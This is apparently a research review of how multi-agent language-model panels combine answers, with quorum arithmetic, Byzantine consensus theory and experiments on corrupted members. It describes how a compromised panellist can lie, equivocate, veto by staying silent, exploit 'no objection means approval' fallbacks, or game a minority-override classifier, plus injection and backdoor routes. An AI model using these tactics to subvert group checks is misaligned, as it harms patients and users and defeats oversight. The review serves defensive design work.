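# Robustness of multi-agent language-model systems to corrupted members: consensus, abstention and failure to agree

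## How can a group decision by language models end?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to write replies to questions and requests. Several models, or several copies of one, can work as a group in which each member answers the same question and a fixed procedure turns the answers into one decision. Developers build such groups because the members may make different mistakes, so the group can be right more often than one member alone. Some groups only answer test questions, while others approve actions. For example, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of models that votes on whether an automated account may change a live computing system that it could previously only read.

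Any member of such a group may be corrupted, which means faulty, manipulated or hostile. The other members are honest only in the sense that they follow the procedure, and they may still be mistaken. For example, a pharmacy's software might ask a panel of five models to judge the claim that two drugs on a prescription are safe to take together, when the combination is in fact dangerous.

### Three ways to combine the answers

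In the simplest design, each model judges the claim without seeing the others' work, and a program counts the answers and returns the most common one. The designer can also set a quorum, which is the number of matching votes required before the group accepts an answer, for example four of five instead of three.

In a debate, each model first answers alone. In every later round, it reads its peers' answers from the previous round and may change its own. After the last round, the program takes a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures the effect of this communication by treating an independent vote as a debate with zero rounds. On average, debate was less accurate than the independent vote. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72.1% for one model alone, 76.9% for the vote and 73.8% for the best form of debate. For Llama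 3.1 8B, another small model, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

A debate also needs a rule for stopping. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules on panels of three models. Under some rules, the discussion ended once a majority, about two thirds, or all of the members agreed. Under the others, the panel voted after the third round and held another round of discussion if the vote was tied.

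In pooling, each model gives a probability for each answer, and the program combines these probabilities. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average known as a linear opinion pool: P(y) = w₁p₁(y) + … + w₅p₅(y), where pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives to answer y and the weights add up to one. The result can differ from a vote. If three models give "safe" a probability of 0.6 and two give it 0.05, "safe" wins the vote three to two, but its equal-weight average is only 0.38. If a developer has access to the models' internal probabilities, the program can average them word by word as the group writes, as the survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

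Multiplying the members' probabilities and rescaling them gives a corrupted member far more power than averaging them does. With equal weights, one member of five can move an average by at most 0.2. Suppose four honest models give "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and a corrupted one gives it 0.0001. The average for "unsafe" is still 0.72, but the rescaled product puts about 60% on "safe". Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that products beat averages on a range of text-generation tasks, so a designer may have to give up some quality in ordinary use for protection against an extreme member.

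### How a member becomes corrupted, and what it can do

A member can be corrupted without an attacker. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) studies "clumsy" agents, which make frequent errors, alongside malicious ones, and simulates both by inserting mistakes into agents' messages. The difference between a faulty agent and an honest one that makes mistakes is a matter of degree. For example, a model that misjudges one hard claim is still honest, but one that reports every drug combination as safe because its database has broken is faulty.

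Text can also corrupt a model that reads it, because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of words, and a sentence in a document may work as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the command arrives through the environment or a third party, such as in an email, a web page, a tool's output or a message from a peer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the effect normally ends when the model's current working text ends, unless the system copies the planted words into memory, a settings file or another agent. One doctored drug leaflet could therefore corrupt a single panellist for a single prescription, or all five panellists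 at once if they all read it.

Other attacks start inside the member. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, corrupts one agent by altering its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. When different organisations supply the members, one member's operator may want the wrong outcome. Corruption can then spread to other members. In the six-agent test system of *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), instructions that one agent passed to another succeeded 31% of the time.

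A corrupted panellist has four broad options. It can lie about its judgement, or stay silent and leave the others waiting. In a debate, it can argue, which gives it influence beyond its own vote. It can also equivocate (send different messages to different peers), but only if members have private channels rather than a shared transcript. *TAMAS* distinguishes an agent that persuades from one that produces contradictory or nonsensical output, and considers the second easier to detect. It calls only the second "Byzantine", but the term comes from distributed computing, the study of cooperating computers, where it covers any arbitrary misbehaviour, including persuasion.

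### Four endings

| Ending | What happens on the panel | What the pharmacy's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | Four honest models answer "unsafe" and outvote the corrupted one | "Unsafe" |
| False agreement | Two honest models err and join the corrupted one, in a group that needs three votes | "Safe" |
| No consensus | The same three-to-two split, in a group that needs four votes, lasts until time runs out | No decision |
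| Deliberate abstention | The pooled probability of "safe" is 0.45, in a range where the designer's rule forbids an answer | A referral to the pharmacist |

In both of the top two rows, the software receives an agreed answer, and the agreement alone does not show which answer is false. Wang and colleagues write that "agreement is not evidence of correctness."

A group of models can fail to reach consensus even when nobody has attacked it. When Kaesberg and colleagues let each model approve any number of answers, the panel reached no agreed solution in 59% of cases. The models often approved every answer, so the votes tied.

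Timeouts and abstentions come about differently, though evaluations can easily lump them together because both leave the software without an answer. A timeout occurs when the deadline passes before enough matching votes arrive, and it gives little indication of the cause. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied networks in which messages may take arbitrarily long and processes have no synchronised clocks, so no process can tell a stopped peer from a slow one. They proved that every deterministic agreement protocol in such a network has some run that never reaches a decision, even if only one process stops and none lies. A deadline avoids endless waiting by treating lateness as failure, so a slow honest model and a silent hostile one look the same.

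An abstention is an output that the system produces by examining the evidence and applying a rule for withholding an answer, and it can include what the system found. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a calibrated threshold selects the answers that remain plausible. The system acts on the answer if only one remains. If several remain, it passes the shortened list to a person, who then knows what is in doubt. Abstention by the whole system differs from a single member's refusal to vote. He and Yu class a member's abstentions with its rejections and timeouts as unusable support, because none of these helps a sound proposal reach its quorum. If enough members are cautious, the system can therefore fail to reach consensus without having decided to abstain.

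### What happens after "no answer"

Whether a missing answer does harm depends on the fallback, the step that follows it. If the pharmacy's software holds the prescription until someone clears it, a failed vote delays the prescription, which may itself matter to a patient in urgent need. If the software treats the lack of an objection as permission, a failed vote releases a dangerous combination of drugs. In that case, a corrupted member that cannot win the vote can still get the drugs released by preventing a decision.

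Retrying when a group reaches no consensus can turn a harmless non-answer into a wrong answer. Suppose each attempt independently ends in correct agreement with probability 0.6, false agreement with probability 0.1 and no consensus with probability 0.3. A system that repeats until it gets an answer ends in false agreement with probability 0.1/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 14%, compared with 10% for a single attempt. Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same models read the same documents and a member that blocked one vote can block the next.

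Referring a case to a person is safer only if that person has the time and knowledge to judge it. Deliberate abstention has an advantage over a timeout because the designer has planned for it and can supply the remaining options. After a timeout, the pharmacist may learn only that the panel failed.

### The Byzantine generals problem

Computer scientists studied groups with untrustworthy members long before language models existed. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) considered processors that must share private values, such as clock readings, when an unknown few of them are faulty. A faulty processor may send false values, send nothing, or send different values to different peers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem as a now-familiar story about generals camped around an enemy city. They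 communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, although some of them may be traitors. The paper reduces this task to one commander sending an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

The pharmacy panel shows why the task is hard. If two honest models favour "safe", two favour "unsafe", and each member counts the votes for itself, the corrupted fifth member can split the group by telling the first pair "safe" and the second pair "unsafe". Each pair then counts a three-to-two majority for its own view, even though every honest member has applied the majority rule correctly. A single counting program would prevent this, but the whole group would then depend on that program.

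Pease and colleagues solved the problem by having members relay what they hear. In their smallest case, four processors with at most one faulty, each processor sends its value to the other three and then tells them what it received. Each processor then has three reports of every peer's value, one direct and two relayed. If at least two match, it records that value; otherwise it records a default, "NIL". The honest processors end up with identical lists, so they reach the same decision by applying the same rule. Without signed messages, such methods need more than two thirds of the members to be honest. In the 1982 paper, which describes the members as generals, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default. A missing order therefore cannot block the decision, but it can cause a retreat, and the paper leaves open whether retreating is a good idea.

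Validity, a term that recurs in work on language models, is a condition that the agreed value must meet. It excludes trivial solutions such as always answering "safe". Of its many versions, *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) defines weak validity as follows: if all members are correct and propose the same value, the group must decide on that value. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language models try to agree on a number, and required the final number to be one that an honest member had proposed at the start.

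A procedure has liveness if it eventually produces a decision. More generally, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a liveness property as requiring that something good eventually happens, and a safety property as requiring that something bad never does. No finite wait can disprove liveness, because the decision may still come, so experimenters set a limit. Berdoz and colleagues stopped each run after 50 rounds and counted any still undecided as no consensus.

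Neither property guarantees that the agreed value is true. If all five panellists are honest and all five wrongly answer "safe", weak validity requires the group to answer "safe". If the honest members disagree, the rule that an honest member must have proposed the answer allows either answer.

Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop traitors from causing a "bad plan" but declined to define one. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That argument may hold for battle plans, but it fails for the prescription, where one answer is wrong however the panel divides. For computers, they also assumed that working processors that receive the same input produce the same correct output. Even then, they noted, a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and the method guarantees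 only that all processors use the same values.

Language models break that assumption, since members with the same input can give different answers, or the same wrong one. He and Yu therefore distinguish whether the group agreed under the protocol, whether what it agreed on is valid, and whether it is safe to act on. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, add that the classical theorems show only that a suitable algorithm exists. A model that has only been asked to cooperate might not follow that algorithm.

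### Counting answers and errors

Describing a system that may decline to answer requires at least two figures. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the trade-off between them, in which a classifier can lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions.

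If the panel receives 100 prescriptions, answers 70 and gets 7 of those wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 7/70, or 10%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, recommend a further measure for comparing methods, generalized risk, which divides the same errors by all the questions, giving 7/100, or 7%. A panel that answers only 20 and gets 2 wrong has the same selective risk of 10% but a generalized risk of 2%, and it leaves the pharmacist 80 prescriptions to decide instead of 30. Wang and colleagues use "coverage" in a different sense, for how often the correct answer is in the set of options that their system retains. A set containing both "safe" and "unsafe" always includes the correct answer but doesn't show which one it is.

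None of these figures shows how the 30 unanswered cases divide between timeouts and abstentions, or what happened to them. The total number of errors depends on who or what handles those cases, even though the panel's coverage and selective risk stay the same. If all 30 go to a pharmacist who is wrong on one in ten, they add 3 errors, for a total of 10 in 100. If the software instead releases all 30 prescriptions and half are dangerous, they add 15, for a total of 22.

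## How does the voting threshold trade false agreement against no consensus?

Raising the quorum makes a few wrong votes less likely to produce a group answer, but it also makes correct votes less likely to produce one. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on the size of the group, the number of corrupted members and the honest members' error rate. The quorum also has an upper and a lower limit, which depend only on the number of members and how many are corrupted, whatever the question.

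### How large must a quorum be?

Suppose a group has n members, at most f of them are corrupted, and an answer needs q votes. *Secret Quorums* (2024), which studies computers that validate payments, distinguishes two threats from a corrupted member: it may approve two conflicting payments, or it may not respond. So q must be low enough to reach when f members don't respond, but high enough that f members voting twice can't get two conflicting answers accepted.

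If all f corrupted members stay silent, at most n − f votes can arrive, so the honest members can reach consensus on their own only if q ≤ n − f. This assumes that their messages eventually arrive and that they all vote for the same answer. He and Yu relax the second assumption by also subtracting u, the number of honest members who give a sound proposal no usable support, so the limit becomes q ≤ n − f − u.

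The lower limit prevents two conflicting commitments, such as one part of the pharmacy's software accepting "safe" while another accepts "unsafe". Each commitment needs q voters and the group has n members, so the two sets of voters share at least 2q − n members. If 2q − n is greater than f, at least one shared member is honest. An honest member votes only once on a question, so the two commitments cannot both exist. This holds however slowly messages travel and whether or not the honest members are right, provided nobody can forge another member's vote.

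Both limits can hold only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. At the highest permitted quorum, q = n − f, the two sets of voters share at least n − 2f members, and that number exceeds f only if n is greater than 3f. *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021) verifies that a quorum of n − f meets both limits whenever n is greater than 3f, so the condition is also sufficient. For the five-model pharmacy panel, only a quorum of 4 meets both limits with one corrupted member, and no quorum does with two.

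The quorum that designers often quote, 2f + 1, is right only when n is exactly 3f + 1. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for ten members of which two may be corrupted, which gives a quorum of 5. Two groups of five out of ten may have no members in common. One of the paper's rules also requires the leading answer to be at least one vote ahead, which ensures a single winner in any one count but would not protect members who count separately. If the eight honest members split four to four, the two corrupted ones can tell each side they voted with it, so each side sees its own answer win six to four. The two limits allow only a quorum of 7 or 8 in that group.

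A smaller group is enough if something prevents double voting. For example, when one trusted program records a single vote from each member, any quorum of more than half rules out two winners, and 2f + 1 members suffice. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that groups without a central vote counter need at least 3f + 1 members unless at least 2f + 1 of them contain a component that an attacker cannot corrupt.

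Neither limit prevents the group from accepting a wrong answer, so He and Yu add a third condition, q > f + e, where e is the largest number of honest members expected to endorse the same invalid proposal. They keep e separate from f because an honest member that errs still votes only once and so cannot create conflicting commitments. Suppose that one member is corrupted, up to two honest members may endorse the same invalid proposal, and one honest member may fail to support a valid one. Six members with a quorum of 4 meet all three conditions. Counting the two mistaken members as corrupted would raise f to 3, and the 3f + 1 rule would then require ten members instead of six.

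### Seven members, one of them corrupted

These conditions show what corruption a group can tolerate, but not how often it will succeed. Suppose seven models answer a yes/no question and a trusted program counts the votes. One of the seven is corrupted and always votes for the wrong answer. Each of the six honest members is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

The probability that exactly k of the six honest members are right is C(6,k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁶⁻ᵏ, where C(6,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from six. This gives 26.2% for six right, 39.3% for five, 24.6% for four, 8.2% for three and 1.7% for two or fewer. With a quorum of 4, the group answers correctly if at least four honest members are right, which happens 90.1% of the time. The corrupted member votes for the wrong answer, so that answer wins if at least three honest members are wrong, which happens in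 the remaining 9.9% of cases.

| Quorum | Correct agreement | False agreement | No consensus | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 1.7% | 32.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 0.2% | 73.6% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.006% | 99.994% | 100% |

Raising the quorum from 4 to 5 loses three correct answers for every wrong one it prevents, while raising it from 5 to 6 loses about 26.

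For seven members with one corrupted, quorums of 5 and 6 both satisfy the two counting limits. Yet even at quorum 5, the group fails to decide about a third of the time, because the upper limit rests on the assumption that all honest members agree, and in practice they don't always. At quorum 5, the group can tolerate an error by one honest member, but an error by a second blocks the correct answer.

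At quorum 7, the corrupted member can veto every correct answer. The only answers that still pass are those on which all six honest members are wrong, so the selective risk jumps to 100%. Any quorum above n − f gives the corrupted members this veto, and they can use it just by not voting. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a citizen task force on public housing that adopted a two-thirds voting rule. Some members disrupted the votes by strategically staying away, and the procedure failed.

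Seven honest members with the same accuracy would be right 96.7% of the time at quorum 4 and wrong the other 3.3%. Corrupting one of them lowers correct agreement by 6.6 percentage points and raises false agreement by the same amount. At quorum 5, the same corruption lowers correct agreement by more, from 85.2% to 65.5%, but nearly all of the loss becomes no consensus, and false agreement rises only from 0.5% to 1.7%. With the higher quorum, the attack thus mainly causes missing answers instead of wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the fallback used when members fail to agree.

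Experiments with honest models show a similar trade-off. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) varied how many copies of a model had to give the same answer before the group returned it. The paper proves that raising this threshold can never increase the share of all questions answered correctly, because it only removes answers, but it can make the remaining answers more reliable. With 50 copies of Llama 3 70B on multiplication problems, the share of returned answers that were right rose from 61% to 88% as the threshold rose. When copies of the smaller 8B model extracted the severity of a leaking valve from 500 notes about heart patients, this share rose from 70% for a single model to 93% under the strictest voting.

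Real votes can also go missing, and the rule must then count each missing vote as approval or rejection. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged whether feedback on faulty student programs was valid. About 9.7% of the judgements were missing or unusable. The models were also lenient, and most recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A simple majority caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a rule that let any four models veto caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

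If all 14 models vote, a four-vote veto is the same as requiring 11 approvals. The two rules differ when votes are missing, because a missing vote counts as a rejection under an approval quorum and as an approval under a veto. Counting missing votes as approvals did little harm in that study because most of the feedback was valid. On a panel that releases prescriptions, it would help an attacker who can stop honest members from voting.

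### Errors that no threshold removes

The seven-member calculation treats honest members' errors as independent. Suppose instead that all the honest members make the same error on 5% of questions, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated drug guidance, and behave as before on the other 95%. On that 5%, all seven votes go to the wrong answer, so it passes at every quorum. False agreement is therefore 5% plus 0.95 times its earlier value, which is 14.4% at quorum 4, 6.6% at quorum 5, 5.2% at quorum 6 and just over 5% at quorum 7.

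Adding more copies of the same models would not lower this floor. He and Yu prove more generally that if one hidden cause makes honest members endorse the same invalid proposal, and there are enough of them to fill a quorum, the probability of false agreement is at least the probability of that cause.

A stricter quorum can make the returned answers less reliable. Raising the quorum from 5 to 6 cuts correct agreement from 62.3% to 24.9% but leaves most of the shared errors, so selective risk (the share of returned answers that are wrong) rises from 9.6% to 17.1%.

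The floor on false agreement is lower if some honest members escape the shared error. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters with a hidden failure state that changes every voter's error rate, though each voter still errs independently within that state. In the seven-member example, if the shared failure makes each honest member wrong with probability 0.9 instead of 1, false agreement at quorum 6 falls from 5.2% to 4.6%.

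A misleading question can also lead a group to converge on a wrong answer, even without a hidden common event. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues consider independent copies of a model that choose a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. As the group grows, its chance of answering correctly approaches zero, even under the most permissive threshold.

Measurements on real panels support a floor but not the reversal at high quorums. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, the panel was right on 88.8% of the questions where at least three models agreed and 92.5% of those where all four did. Requiring all four to agree reduced coverage from 71.8% to 53.4%. Unanimity probably helped because real questions vary in difficulty and full agreement tends to pick out the easy ones, whereas all ordinary questions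 in the seven-member example are equally hard. On two other tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, even unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to shared error.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

The best threshold depends on how harmful wrong answers and missing answers are. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer and c the loss from an abstention, with no loss from a right answer. If the group's answer is right with probability p, returning it gives an expected loss of (1 − p)L. This is less than c only if p is greater than 1 − c/L.

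Suppose that releasing a dangerous prescription carries a loss of 100 units and referring one to the pharmacist a loss of 5. The group should then answer only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 − 5/100, or 95%. In the original seven-member example, without shared error, the winning side is right 75% of the time in a four-to-three vote and 96.2% of the time in a five-to-two vote, so the designer should choose quorum 5. The average loss per question is also lowest at quorum 5, at 3.3 units, compared with 9.9 at quorum 4, 3.8 at quorum 6 and 5 if everything goes to the pharmacist. If the loss from a wrong answer were only 10 units, the required probability would drop to 50% and quorum 4 would be best.

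These figures count a failed vote as costing the same as a planned abstention. That is reasonable only if both have the same fallback.

With the 5% floor of shared error, quorum 5 has an expected loss of 8.2 units per question. No quorum can bring the loss below 5, because the shared errors alone contribute 0.05 × 100, so the pharmacy would do at least as well by referring every prescription. If the rate of shared error is c/L or higher, the panel does no better than referring every case, whatever the quorum.

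To apply the rule, a designer needs a trustworthy value of p. The designer can estimate p from the number of matching votes only after testing the system on questions with known answers, and an attacker can later change how the vote count relates to p. For example, the right value of p for a six-to-one vote depends on whether the corrupted member is the dissenter or has joined the majority.

### Voting and consensus rules in model debates

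The binomial calculation does not apply to debates, because members influence one another's votes. Kaesberg and colleagues measured the effect of the decision rule by changing only that part of the debate. They tested four voting rules and three consensus rules on panels made up of copies of either Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B.

Three of the six tests, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, measured mainly knowledge. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, and GPQA has specialist science questions. The other three tests measured reasoning. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer, StrategyQA requires several inference steps, and MuSR is a set of murder mysteries. The table gives average scores in percent. The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which members so often approved every answer. "Alone" means one model that reasons step by step.

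| Test | 8B alone | 8B voting | 8B consensus | 70B alone | 70B voting | 70B consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

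Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks, based on their results with the 8B model. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average on reasoning, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge. MuSR contributed most to the reasoning gap, because the 8B model failed to follow the prompt there when working alone or under consensus rules. The 70B model did not have this problem, and consensus scored slightly higher than voting on MuSR. With the larger model, the average advantage of voting on reasoning shrank to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from SQuAD 2.0, and the advantage of consensus on knowledge shrank to 0.7 points.

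Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. In a group of three, the majority rule and the two-thirds supermajority rule both require two members to agree, yet scores under the two rules differed by up to 3.9 points on a single test.

The debates rarely failed to reach agreement, except under approval voting. On MMLU, 59.5% of debates under the unanimity rule ended in the first round, and only 2.7% reached the fifth and final round. Despite agreeing quickly, the panels scored only 54.2% under that rule. Kaesberg and colleagues observed that members often only refined the first member's answer. When every member had to draft its own answer first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average.

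If extra rounds did not settle a tied vote, their system returned the first member's answer. It therefore never abstained, and its accuracy scores mix real group decisions with the answers of one model. They tested no corrupted members, but under such a rule a corrupted first member could get its answer accepted without winning the vote, by keeping the group divided.

Other systems also force a result. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a tie leads to one more round of critique and voting, after which a fixed ranking of the members' roles picks the winner. The paper reports how often each voting rule needed the ranking, so readers can distinguish results decided by vote from those decided by rank. Kaesberg's thesis also tested a judge, a single model that chooses among the answers. The judge did well on logic tests, but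 a corrupted judge would control the outcome alone.

In a later test on legal questions, the better rule depended on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, asked panels of three whether given articles of Japanese law supported a conclusion. Consensus beat voting with two larger models, by 88.5% to 84.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 88.6% to 85.2% for Qwen3-32B. Voting beat consensus with two small ones, by 89.4% to 87.2% for Qwen3-8B and by 68.5% to 64.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking for any one model is uncertain, because the three yearly test sets had only 264 questions in total and some averages varied by about three points between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, both rules scored below the single model's 71.9%.

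Nguyen and colleagues required unanimity at first but accepted a supermajority at the turn limit, to prevent deadlock. On a yes/no question, two of three members always agree, so this fallback guarantees a decision. It also removes the main protection of the unanimity rule, because two wrong members can hold out until the turn limit and then outvote a correct third one.

A rule based only on vote counts cannot identify the cases where the outvoted member is right. In debates among three different models on six benchmarks, *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that the minority was correct in roughly a quarter of split cases. A small classifier, trained on the debate logs to decide when to overturn the majority, was correct in 81.2% of its reversals. However, a corrupted member writes part of the log that the classifier uses, so it could try to write its dissent in a way that gets the majority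 overturned.

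## Does a corrupted member block agreement or change its content?

The debates in the last section had right and wrong answers, so a low score could mean that the members disagreed or that they agreed on a mistake. Researchers can study agreement alone with games in which any answer is acceptable as long as every member gives the same one. A corrupted member can still do harm in such a game by keeping the group from agreeing or by changing what it agrees on. Berdoz and colleagues found that corrupted members mostly blocked agreement, but they had instructed those members to block it. Other experiments show that an attacker with a different goal can change what the group agrees on.

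### A game with no right answer

In the game of Berdoz and colleagues, each honest member starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each member proposes a number and gives a short public reason. All members see the proposals and then vote to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all members, including the corrupted ones, vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

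If the members vote to stop, the run counts as valid consensus when all the honest members hold the same number and one of them started with it. Any other run that ends in a vote to stop counts as invalid consensus, including those where the honest members still held different numbers.

When every member is honest, the group can solve this game by all adopting the lowest number from the first round. Language models that had to work out their own strategy did much worse. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without corrupted members ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and both models often ran out of time. Valid consensus was also less common in larger groups, falling from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

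The instructions may explain some of these failures. Honest members were supposed to look at what most members were proposing and pick a number that would help the group agree. But when eight members start with random numbers, all eight numbers are different in 56% of games. There is therefore often no most common number to follow, and the instructions included no rule for breaking ties.

### The cost of a warning

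In runs with no corrupted members, Berdoz and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, one of which warned that the network might contain members trying to prevent agreement. With the warning, Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and agreement took about twice as long.

In the paper's appendix, the prompt without the warning states that the network has no malicious members and tells each model to trust the others. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore the difference between warning the models and reassuring them, although the paper describes it as the difference between mentioning corrupted members and not mentioning them. A prompt that left the subject out might well have given a rate between the two.

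A warning could slow a group down because it makes an odd proposal harder to interpret. If seven members propose 20 and one proposes 35, a warned member has to decide whether to ignore the eighth as corrupted or wait for it as honest. A member told that all its peers are honest should wait. But a designer can't safely tell members this if the group might have a corrupted member, because a model that treats all its peers as honest is easier to steer.

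### Eight honest members and up to four corrupted ones

Berdoz and colleagues added one to four corrupted members to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B and ran each setting 25 times. On their project page, they write that valid consensus "quickly collapses". Most of the failed runs timed out, and invalid consensus stayed rare. Its true rate is uncertain with only 25 runs per setting, since even a count of zero is compatible with a rate of up to about 13%.

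The mix of failures partly reflects the corrupted members' instructions. Their goal was to prevent the honest members from all holding the same number when the game stopped, so they could win either by making the game time out or by getting it to stop while the honest members were divided. However, their voting instructions called "continue" "usually best" and recommended "stop" only if the honest members had already agreed. This discouraged them from trying to end the game early while the honest members were divided, which would have produced invalid consensus instead of timeouts. With four corrupted members voting to stop, only four of the eight honest members would have had to join them to end the game.

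Under the stopping rule, the corrupted members could also cause timeouts simply by never voting to stop. The table shows how many honest votes the group needs in that case.

| Corrupted members | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest members who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four corrupted members, the group needs all eight honest members to vote to stop. A single honest member that keeps voting to continue can therefore make a run time out, even when all eight hold the same number. Occasional votes to continue would not be enough. If each honest member votes to stop with probability 0.9 in every round, all eight do so in 43% of rounds, and the game soon ends.

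The honest members' instructions could have produced such a member. One line read that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", while others required only agreement among the honest members and added that malicious ones might never agree. A model that followed the first line literally would never vote to stop while a corrupted member held a different number. Some timeouts may therefore result from the voting rule and the wording rather than from real disagreement about the number.

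The low rate of invalid consensus does not rule out steering either. A corrupted member can try to raise the result by arguing for the highest number that any honest member started with. With eight honest members, this number is about 44 on average, well above the middle of the range. If the group settles on it, the run counts as valid consensus, even though the corrupted member chose the result.

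Berdoz and colleagues also required each corrupted member to send the same message to everyone, so it could not equivocate. They acknowledge that they tested only one strategy for the corrupted members and two models from one family. Their results show that a few obstructive members can stop a group of this kind from finishing. Anand and Pappas likewise found that prompted models can fail to agree even when few enough members are corrupted for a suitable algorithm to succeed. Neither finding shows that an attacker who wants a particular outcome would only cause a deadlock.

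### Blocking without a stop vote

A corrupted member can also block agreement when it has no vote. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* with three honest copies of GPT-4o and one attacker. Each member has a whole-number position from 0 to 20. In each round, it sends a short message and chooses its next position. The game ends when the three honest members have the same position, or after ten rounds. The attacker's position does not count towards agreement, so the attacker can affect the result only through what the others see and read.

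Sun and colleagues gave each of the three honest members a stubborn, suggestible or neutral personality, and ran each of the ten possible mixes 50 times per condition, for 500 runs in each. The three agreed in 95% of runs when the fourth member was also honest, with a neutral personality. They agreed in 86% when the fourth was an attacker instructed to prevent agreement, and in 83% when it was an attacker trained to do so. Chance could explain the difference between the two attackers, but not the drop from 95%.

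The averages combine groups that responded very differently. With three suggestible members, the prompted attacker cut agreement from 96% to 72%. With two stubborn members and one neutral one, agreement rose from 82% to 92% under the prompted attacker and to 96% under the trained one. An increase of 14 points is only seven runs out of 50, so it may be chance. It could also be real, because an attacker that keeps naming one position could give a divided group a position to agree on. This game has no validity condition, so if all three honest members move to the attacker's position, they have agreed and the attack counts as a failure.

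In *Persuasion from Within*, a follow-up from the same university, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same game with more models and 1,000 runs per condition. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the three honest members agreed.

| Honest members | No attacker | Prompted attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
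| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.1 | 56.1 | 28.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

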